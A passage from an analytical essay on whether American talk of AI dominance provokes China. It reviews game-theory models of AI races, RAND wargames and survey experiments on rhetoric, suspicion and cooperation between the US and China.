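The advocates' best defence is that American intentions were already visible from policy. The chip controls that followed Sullivan's speech were nearly two years old when the essay appeared, and Chinese officials could already see from them that Washington wanted to hold back their computing industry. The defence succeeds on this point, and it greatly reduces how much any one essay can be blamed for China's pursuit of its own chips.

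But official policy is much less explicit than the essays about the purpose of the lead. Aschenbrenner wrote about disabling an enemy's nuclear forces, and Amodei hoped that "robust military superiority" could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's words as a clear reason for China and Russia to fear for their security. No export rule contains such language. Planners in Beijing would still give a private citizen's essay less weight than a budget, but they would have to take it more seriously once a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI and the White House adopted the language of dominance.

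Hanania's question applies to the critics as well. Katzke and Futerman, and Hendrycks and colleagues, also publicly warn that superintelligence might overturn nuclear deterrence, and explain why China might attack an American project. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also likely to underestimate the danger of losing control. A warning strong enough to make Beijing careful could also make it afraid of coming second. The critics can try to reduce that fear by offering mutual restraint along with the warning, but advocates who promise to win first give Beijing a reason to hurry.

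## Mathematical models of an AI race

A two-player game can show when an American promise to win would give Beijing a reason to speed up its own AI development. Katzke and Futerman describe one such game, a trust dilemma. Other researchers have modelled hostility, secrecy, the size of a lead and attempts to reassure a rival.

### When an announcement can start a race

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. This is an assurance game, in which each country does best by matching its rival's choice. It gets 4 rather than 3 by holding back when its rival does, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when its rival does.

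Let p be one country's estimate of the probability that the other will race. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. The two are equal when p is one third, so the country races if its estimate is higher than that. At an estimate of 0.2, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If the rival then announces a bid for dominance and the estimate rises to 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the country races. The rival can foresee this and has reason to race too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, although neither country's technology, budget or interests have changed.

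If racing alone is instead worth 5, the expected payoff is 5 − 3p from racing and 4 − 4p from holding back, where p is the probability that the other country races. Racing is therefore better by 1 + p, whatever p is. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if both held back, but the announcement cannot start a race, because each was going to race anyway.

Even in the assurance game, an announcement matters only if it carries the estimate across the threshold. A shift from 0.05 to 0.3 or from 0.4 to 0.9 changes nothing, but a shift from 0.3 to 0.35 starts a race. A very hostile speech could therefore have no effect while a mild one has a large effect, which makes it hard to test the acceleration claim by looking for a link between harsh words and Chinese spending. The game also allows only two choices. A real government that is already racing can still spend more,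 so an announcement might speed up a race even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How hostility affects safety

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in a journal in 2016), models teams that have already decided to race and choose only how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

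A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams, that each knows its own capability but not the others', and that every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A team with capability c then has a chance of c^(n−1) of being the strongest. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

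- It loses ε × c^(n−1), because its AI is more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway.
- It overtakes rivals that are slightly stronger. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each race it wins this way is worth es.

How many rivals it overtakes depends on how closely the scores are packed. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety. If safety rises by k for each unit of capability, the cut takes the team past rivals up to ε/(1 − k) stronger than itself. The gain is therefore es × ε(n − 1)c^(n−2)/(1 − k). When no team wants to change its mind, the gain equals the loss, which simplifies to e(n − 1)s = (1 − k)c. Since s = kc, it follows that

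s = c/(ne − e + 1).

With two teams this becomes s = c/(1 + e). The strongest possible team makes its AI 67 per cent safe at an enmity of 0.5 and 50 per cent safe at an enmity of 1. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of two thirds, so the winner's average safety is 44 per cent at the lower enmity and 33 per cent at the higher one. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the chance of disaster from about 56 per cent to 67 per cent. These two figures match the general formula from Armstrong and colleagues, 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)), where µ is the highest possible capability.

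Hostile rhetoric could plausibly raise enmity (e), because a government that hears its rival promise lasting dominance has reason to care more about losing. But by the same formula, the chance of disaster is still about one third when enmity is close to zero, because a team that took full care would lose to a less careful one. Most of the danger at an enmity of 0.5 therefore comes from the race itself and would remain without the hostile rhetoric.

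Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, and conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". A coalition of democracies would do some of this by reducing the number of competitors, but it could also make the remaining rival more hostile. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a 72 per cent chance of disaster. Merging them into two blocs reduces it to 56 per cent if enmity stays the same, but only to 67 per cent if enmity rises to 1. In this example, a coalition could lose about two thirds of the benefit of forming because of the way it talks about its rival.

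These results depend on several strong assumptions. Nobody can stay out of the race, so the model cannot show whether an announcement starts a race. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Most importantly, each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit, and capability varies by no more than one unit. If capability varies between 0 and 2, skimping on safety has less effect on who wins, and the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 falls from 67 per cent to 33 per cent.

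### Whether it is dangerous to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues also compared a race in which teams know only their own capabilities with one in which nobody knows any capability and one in which everybody knows them all. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every capability |
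|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams do not know whether they are strong or weak. A team that knows it is weak can tell when a gamble is worthwhile, and it cuts corners.

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, written Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it loses, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, the leader makes its AI only 20 per cent safe at an enmity of 1, and 40 per cent safe at an enmity of 0.5.

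Public knowledge is usually more dangerous when capability varies widely, because two teams are then more likely to be nearly level than to both be weak. Doubling the highest possible capability reduces the chance that both teams are very weak by three quarters, but reduces the chance that they are nearly level by only half. The first row of the table is an exception, and Armstrong and colleagues note that openness can be safer than partial secrecy when capability varies little and enmity is low.

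The danger of openness also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with a contest that luck can decide. A country whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and more than 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

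Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that knowing a rival's capability increases the danger only in highly decisive races. Two rivals who learn that they are level will cut corners if a tiny improvement settles the race, but they have much less reason to if it only slightly improves their odds. In less decisive races, openness mainly reduces competition between countries that discover they are far apart. In the case the paper plots, openness starts to increase the danger when m, the decisiveness of the race, reaches about 6, at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

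They illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but gave no proof. The US Air Force believed its country was far behind, and America built missiles quickly. In 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. An honest count would probably have calmed American fears. They illustrate the opposite danger with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which proved to Americans that the two countries were close and set off the space race.

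This result makes talk of a *decisive* lead more dangerous than talk of a lead. A politician who says that whoever is first will rule the world is claiming that m is very high. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat m as a fact that both countries know, so speeches cannot change it in their model. They suggest removing this assumption in later work, and expect that a country might then cut corners if it thought its rival considered the race decisive, even if it did not think so itself. Countries in their model also cannot choose whether capabilities are secret or public, whereas in reality American companies choose to publish benchmark scores and Beijing chooses what to reveal about its military projects.

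### Comparing the prize with the danger

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries are in an assurance game and when they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country chooses between careful development and faster development with fewer precautions. Exactly one of them builds AGI and gets a benefit A. The other gets only a smaller benefit, B, from using what its rival has built. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careful country whose rival hurries has a smaller chance, x. If either country hurries, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

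When its rival is careful, a country that hurries raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from the better odds and loses c by hurrying. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as the assurance game.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that the gain from hurrying is 0.2 × 80, or 16. These are the expected payoffs for two values of c:

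| Danger, c | Both careful | Hurry alone | Both hurry | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 35 | 19 |

With a danger of 10, a country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. With a danger of 25, it should be careful if it thinks its rival is less than 36 per cent likely to hurry. This threshold is 1 minus the gain divided by the danger. Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They think it depends on whether both governments believe that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

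In the same calculation, announcing a bid for dominance could also matter by making the rival expect worse treatment if it loses, even if it thinks a race no more likely. If B falls from 20 to 0, the gain from hurrying rises to 20 and the threshold falls from 36 per cent to 20 per cent. A country that put the chance of a race at 25 per cent would be careful before the announcement and hurry after it. If Chinese leaders came to regard losing as a disaster worth −30, the gain would be 26, which is more than the danger of 25, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. This last step goes beyond the model of Abraham and colleagues, who consider only positive values of B, but it is probably the best formal argument that a promise of dominance is worse than a promise to be first. It also gives a reason to make Aschenbrenner's offer not to interfere in China's affairs early in the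 race, because the offer would raise B if Beijing believed it.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger, c, is the same whether one country hurries or both do. Once the rival hurries, staying careful doesn't reduce the danger, so hurrying is always the best response. If a second reckless project added enough danger, holding back could be better even if the rival hurried. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this added danger would change the game.

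Other assumptions about danger produce very different conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, and deploy AGI as if there were no risk. One would expect this if a disaster were equally likely whoever deployed first, since a country that held back would lose the prize without becoming safer. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, considers dangers that accumulate, including misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A country's incentive to hold back depends on how much danger it can remove by doing so, so even a very large danger gives it no incentive if holding back would not reduce that danger.

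### When rivals can watch and respond

If countries choose only once, neither can punish the other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary profits from AI until it does. Both countries agree to be careful, and if either hurries, both hurry from then on.

Whether this threat works depends on how soon AGI is likely. In the case with a danger of 10, both countries hurry if they choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, and that in each round each country earns 3 if both are careful and 2 if both hurry, while a country that hurries alone earns 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, both do better by keeping the agreement. If the chance is 90 per cent, cheating is better, because the game will probably end before the punishment matters. Predicting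 AGI within a year or two could therefore damage cooperation, even without mentioning China.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two AI companies would choose the pacing that Amodei recommends without a government forcing them. Each company can set its speed anywhere from a complete stop to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens.

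If the risk is low, only racing is stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. In between, both are stable, so companies will race if they expect a race and hold back if they expect restraint. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. If the companies kept pace with safety, their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year. If the risk is the same however far they get ahead of safety, pacing pays them better than racing only when the chance of disaster is at least about 10 per cent a year. This threshold is high because the companies care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

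Their model applies to companies, although they think the results might extend to the United States and China. A government should care more than a company about a disaster that kills its citizens, which would make pacing easier. It might also fear foreign domination much more than a company fears lost profit, which would make pacing harder.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. If new capabilities stay inside a company for some time before release, the company can secretly build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to the precipice* finds that knowledge increases danger, but in its model each team chooses its safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other, and a company that knows its rival will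 notice a sprint has less reason to start one. Their model is more relevant to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, where each side would watch the other for years. It favours openness about how fast projects are moving, including inside the laboratories.

### What a lead is worth

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a simple equation to calculate how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. The lead, G, changes each month by ν − a − δG, where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The lead settles at (ν − a)/δ. If the leader stops completely when the lead is G, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

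As an illustration, measure capability in months of progress at the leader's present speed, so that ν is 1. Let the follower's own research be worth 0.3 of a month each month, and let it close 10 per cent of the gap by imitation. The lead then settles at seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured. These inputs are chosen to match that average, not estimated from China's laboratories, but they show how the parts fit together:

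- If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy.
- If the leader slows to half speed, it keeps a lead, but the lead shrinks towards two months.
- If the leader goes slower than 0.3, the follower's own speed, it will eventually fall behind.
- If an announcement makes the follower speed up its own research from 0.3 to 0.5, the leader can stop for less than nine months instead of 12.

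The last result gives a way to measure the harm from provocation if the acceleration claim is true. In this example, provocation shortens the longest possible pause by about a quarter. An advocate could accept this loss if the announcement also won stronger controls that reduced a or δ enough to outweigh it. If those controls could be won without the announcement, the announcement would shorten the pause for no benefit.

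A lead also changes how the follower behaves. In *Racing to the precipice*, a large enough lead makes the leader completely safe, because the second team gives up trying to overtake it by cutting corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deploying a risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use the technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Increasing the lead while announcing a bid for dominance could therefore raise the risk, if the announcement makes rivals more hostile.

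In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside authority to enforce it. But when being first is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is in a middle range. Amodei's coalition offers a similar trade, and the advocates usually treat a larger lead as better for bargaining, but in this model a lead can be too large for a bargain.

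The models assume that players choose by calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but built up a personal risk, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants took unsafe options when they fell behind, which gives a reason to doubt that a laggard will give up. However, the risk fell only on the participant who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides, and no participant announced a plan to dominate the other.

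### Whether a leader can reassure its rival

A government that worries about provoking China might try to reassure it instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a leader that is about to get a decisive strategic advantage. The leader is either aggressive, meaning that it would use the advantage to destroy its rival's sovereignty, or restrained, and only the leader knows which. The rival sees the leader's signal and decides whether to start a preventive war before the advantage arrives.

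Suppose a rival counts war as a loss of 30 and losing its sovereignty as a loss of 100. It will attack when it thinks the chance of losing its sovereignty is above 30 per cent. Patell and Guest emphasise that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it aggressively. If the rival puts these chances at 60, 70 and 50 per cent, their product is 21 per cent and it waits. If American speeches raise the last estimate to 80 per cent, the product becomes 34 per cent and it attacks. A rival that distrusts America's intentions may therefore still hold back if it doubts the technology, and a speech is most dangerous when those doubts are disappearing.

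Lowering the estimate is much harder. An aggressive leader wants to avoid a preventive war at least as much as a restrained one, because the war would end its chance to dominate, so it would send any reassuring message that a restrained leader would send. Patell and Guest show that making a large sacrifice now does not solve this problem, since an aggressive leader would make the same sacrifice and wait.

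A leader can make its promise credible by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks the promise. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain that an aggressive leader would expect from dominance. Damage to America's reputation would probably be too small, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need its allies less. Patell and Guest discuss stronger penalties, such as forfeiting valuable assets, but they call these speculative. They also point out that even a sincere promise may not last, because a later president, or the same one with much more power, may want something else.

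The opening game has the same difficulty. A country always does better when its rival holds back. It gets 4 rather than 0 if it holds back too, and 3 rather than 2 if it races. Peaceful and racing countries would therefore both promise restraint, so a rival learns little from the promise.

By the same reasoning, no calculating country would announce that it was racing for dominance, since this could only alarm its rival. Yet Americans have done so repeatedly, and the models leave out what the speakers hope to gain at home. A rival should learn nothing from tough talk if restrained and aggressive governments gain equally from it, but should take it as a warning if aggressive governments gain more because they need public support for their policies. Without this domestic benefit, Patell and Guest's model explains why reassurance is difficult but not how much a boast should frighten Beijing.

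### Why the models cannot measure beliefs

Every number that decides the outcome in these models represents a government's belief or attitude, and the researchers chose its value rather than observing it. Enmity has no unit, so nobody can measure whether China's is 0.5 or 1. The probability that a rival will race, how bad losing would be and how decisive the race would be can't be measured either.

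The conclusions are very sensitive to these choices. In the opening game, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. The threshold is one third with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs and one ninth in Katzke and Futerman's illustration. All three are assurance games, but a Chinese government that put the chance of American restraint at a quarter would hold back in the last and race in the other two.

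Observing what a country does would not show which game it is playing either, because a country races in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game if it expects its rival to race. Suppose China doubled its spending on AI after an American speech. A supporter of the speech could say that China would have done so anyway, and a critic could say that the speech had ended China's hope that the United States would hold back. The spending is consistent with both explanations. They differ on whether China would stop if it were convinced that the United States had stopped, but convincing it is what Patell and Guest find difficult.

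Most of the models also treat each country as a single decision-maker and assume that all countries see the facts the same way. Abraham and colleagues say they leave out differing perceptions and private information, and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume a shared view of decisiveness. But the acceleration claim is about differing perceptions. An American makes a statement for one audience, and a Chinese official who sees the danger and the prize differently draws a conclusion from it.

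## Strategy games and survey experiments

The models rely on guesses about what governments believe, but researchers can observe how people judge a rival in a hypothetical contest. In a strategy game, officials and experts play out an AI crisis while the organisers record their decisions. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read news stories that differ in one detail, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to that detail. Most such experiments are about subjects other than AI.

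### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

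The moderator supplied the link between the chip ban and the invasion, so the session shows what the organisers think Beijing would do. A designer who believed that export controls deter China could have lowered the odds of an invasion instead. The American team's choice is slightly better evidence, since people with government experience resorted to a total ban so early. But they knew it was a game and that they would not suffer the consequences of a war over Taiwan.

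RAND runs a larger series. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* describes the purpose as preparing policymakers, company leaders and others for disruption by advanced AI, so the games are closer to drills than to experiments. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions in a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so about 13 people attend on average. The emergencies vary widely and include a robot insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

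Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the acceleration claim. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of it, in which participants advised the American president. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

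Here Americans react to a Chinese bid, whereas critics usually ask how China would react to an American one. Participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an entente with China, meaning an agreement between the two rivals rather than a coalition like Amodei's. Many participants also called for more investment, looser energy rules, and a government able to check technical claims for itself.

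These sessions give the acceleration claim some support, since experienced people recommended going faster after hearing of a rival's bid. They also suggest that the effect depends on what the listener already believes about AGI, as it does in Patell and Guest's model of preventive war. But every group heard about the Chinese programme, so we can't tell how many would have asked for more investment and looser energy rules anyway. The news was also much stronger than a speech, because a decision to spend $200 billion shows a government's intentions more clearly than a slogan about winning.

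RAND could test the effect of an announcement with the same scenario. China's leaders would announce the same budget in every session, but in half the sessions they would say they wanted AGI in order to dominate the world, and in the other half they would present the budget as a plan for economic growth. Predd and colleagues report no such comparison. The test would measure how Americans respond to Chinese announcements, so it would not directly test the critics' main claim, which is about how China responds to American ones.

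### How Americans and Chinese read each other's moves

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They tested whether people fail to see how threatening their own country's defensive moves look to the other side, the failure behind a security dilemma. They found it in both publics, and it was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

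As a remedy, the researchers then had people consider the situation from the other country's point of view. This changed which policies people supported, but often towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK* page, which collects his abstracts, this can also backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. That is plausible with AI, since a Chinese official who tries to think like an American reader of Aschenbrenner may well conclude that Washington would use superintelligence to disarm China.

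Other researchers disagree about how often this happens. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on preparing American national security staff for competition with China, also warns that taking the rival's perspective can amplify a conflict. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses survey data from both countries, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, though nationalism influenced it more consistently. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, found that it affected Americans' attitudes to cooperation with China or India only among people weakly attached to a political party. Together, these findings give advisers little reason to rely on empathy to calm the rivalry.

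Reminding people of reassuring facts did not work well either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to ease a security dilemma:

- that defensive weapons can be distinguishable from offensive ones;
- that the two economies depend on each other;
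- that both countries have nuclear weapons;
- that each side's fear feeds the other's.

None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. Describing a democratic lead as defensive is therefore unlikely to reassure Chinese listeners much, particularly because the same AI model can often be used for both attack and defence.

The finding is also a problem for the critics, because if ordinary Chinese people already see American moves as hostile, another speech about dominance may not change their views much. Bell and Quek tested only ways of lowering suspicion, so it could still be easy to raise. But someone who believes that suspicion is this deeply rooted should not also expect careful wording to remove it.

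### Whether hostile words make cooperation harder

In his letter about Amodei's essay, Falcucci relied on a study of hostile descriptions of adversaries. He did not name it, but his description fits *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025). Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov in October and November 2018. All participants read about the terrorist group ISIS, then read an invented news item in which American military and intelligence chiefs said the United States needed to work with Iran to defeat ISIS. Next, they read about a fictional Senator Ramsey, who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing.

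The researchers varied what Ramsey had said earlier. In one version he had said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other he had called Iran's government an apocalyptic cult and compared an agreement with it to an agreement with the devil. They also described him as a Republican to some readers and a Democrat to others, which produced four groups of about 227 people each.

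Readers then rated their support for working with Iran from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Average support was 2.85 when a Republican Ramsey had merely objected and 2.45 when he had used the insults. The predicted share strongly in favour fell from 20 to 9 per cent, and the share strongly against rose from 7 to 16 per cent.

The insults reduced support less when Ramsey was a Democrat. Ghosn and Bayram's published coefficients imply that a Republican's insults cut the odds of a more supportive answer by about 59 per cent, compared with a Republican who did not use them. For a Democrat the cut was about 27 per cent, which is close to the margin of error and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people who see Republicans as the guardians of national security take their warnings about an enemy more seriously.

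The study shows that politicians' insults can make it harder to win support for cooperation later. It fits Amodei's essay less well than Falcucci suggests. Both versions of Ramsey had been firmly hostile to Iran, so the experiment measures the extra harm of calling a country a devil. Calling China authoritarian and a grave danger is closer to the milder version. Across all four groups, 64 per cent of people still supported working with Iran.

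Falcucci acknowledges that the study is about the public, not political leaders. Ghosn and Bayram expect the effect to be weaker among leaders, who see classified information, and they point out that Ronald Reagan signed a missile agreement with the country he had called an evil empire. They also cite an older experiment that better supports Falcucci's argument, in which Americans thought the same disarmament plan was better for the United States when they believed it was Reagan's than when they believed it was Mikhail Gorbachev's. A Chinese reader might similarly reject a reasonable proposal for pacing AI because it came from someone who wanted to keep chips out of China.

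In *Angry Rhetoric*, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo used survey experiments to separate the tone of a politician's attack on the World Trade Organization from its substance, and found that an angry tone by itself reduced support for the organisation. Someone calling for restrictions on China could therefore do less damage to support for joint institutions by making the same argument more calmly. As in the study of Senator Ramsey, the harm is to cooperation. Neither study measured whether respondents wanted to spend more on a race.

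Experiments in China provide the best support for the foreclosure claim. In 2015 Alastair Iain Johnston and Quek asked Chinese citizens how they would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Compared with a leader who gave no explanation, respondents approved more of one who cited the cost of conflict to China's development, invoked the country's peaceful identity or accepted United Nations mediation. They approved less of one who backed down in the face of American military threats, especially if they were nationalists or hawks. If Beijing's negotiators have to worry about public opinion, an American threat could make an agreement harder for them to accept even if they wanted it. Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington leverage, and this experiment suggests that such leverage works better when no one publicizes it.

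Quek and John Koo found something similar during the US-China trade war. The Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by describing the outcome as a win, but this could work less well if the American government also claimed a win, even when the Americans had backed down. A president who signed an AI agreement and then told voters that America had won might make it harder for China to keep its side.

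Beijing also has ways to manage public anger. Quek and Samuel Chan tested the arguments the Chinese government uses to contain hostility to foreigners. The arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a rival in practice, though they did not always change how people felt. They worked less well on the most patriotic citizens. Harsh American language therefore makes an agreement politically harder for Chinese leaders but does not rule it out.

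Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise of restraint to an adversary. In one of Quek's experiments, leaders did lose public support when they entered a conflict after promising not to fight. This makes such promises a little more credible than Patell and Guest feared. But voters can easily see when a war has started, and would find it much harder to see that a president had broken a promise not to use AI to dominate China.

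### The missing test of a stated aim

No published experiment appears to vary only the stated aim of an AI programme and measure how people in the rival country react. Ghosn and Bayram varied a senator's insults and surveyed his fellow citizens. Brutger and colleagues varied the tone. The Chinese experiment on territorial disputes used an American military threat, which is much more than a declared ambition.

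Such a test would be simple to design. Chinese participants would all read about the same American chip rules and new AI model. One group would also read that the purpose was global dominance, another that it was to gain time for safety work, and a third would read no stated purpose. The researchers would then ask how much China should spend on AI, to test the acceleration claim, and whether it should join talks with the United States, to test the foreclosure claim.

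A Republican Ramsey's insults moved support by roughly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person. To detect an effect of that size reliably, researchers need about 65 people for each version of the story, or about 260 if the true effect is half as large. A polling company can easily survey that many Chinese citizens, but nobody running a strategy game is likely to recruit that many of the officials who set China's AI policy.

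Players in a game influence one another, so each session counts as one observation. If RAND had split all 52 of its sessions evenly between two versions of one scenario, it would have had 26 of each and could have reliably detected only a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

The gap between the public and officials may matter less than it seems. Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide. In three large experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to the biases that favour hawkish choices. In another experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less when given new information. If China's leaders behave the same way, Sullivan's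 2022 call for the largest possible lead may have mattered more than anything an American says now, and later reassurance would do little.

These findings apply only partly to Beijing. Much of Kertzer's work on elites used members of Israel's parliament or American foreign-policy specialists, who work under very different pressures from Communist Party officials. He and his colleagues also found that adding detail to a story weakens the effect of whatever the researchers change in it. A real speech about dominance reaches Chinese officials along with years of chip rules, trade disputes and intelligence reports, so it would probably move them less than a short invented story moves a survey respondent.

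Officials in Beijing may also misjudge how closely American speeches reflect what the speakers think. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a noticeable range of opinion on China, but many participants described "hawkflation", or groupthink, in Washington. About a quarter of those surveyed reported some professional pressure. If people sound tougher than they are to protect their careers, a Chinese analyst who counts hostile speeches will overestimate American hostility.

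### Speed or safety in opinion polls

Pollsters have asked Americans how much they want to win an AI race, and the answers depend heavily on what the question mentions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* and Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important American leadership is. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* told voters that America might lose its lead under stricter rules. America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, asked the same people about speed before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

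| Poll | What people had to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | The importance of American leadership, with no cost mentioned | A majority called it important |
| Pew Research Center | The importance of American leadership, with no cost mentioned | 43% extremely or very important; 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup | Rules on safety and data security, or faster development | 80% keep the rules; 9% go faster |
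| Change Research | Stricter rules, or keeping America's lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | How fast to develop AI, after considering the threat from China | 33% as quickly as possible, up from about 19% |

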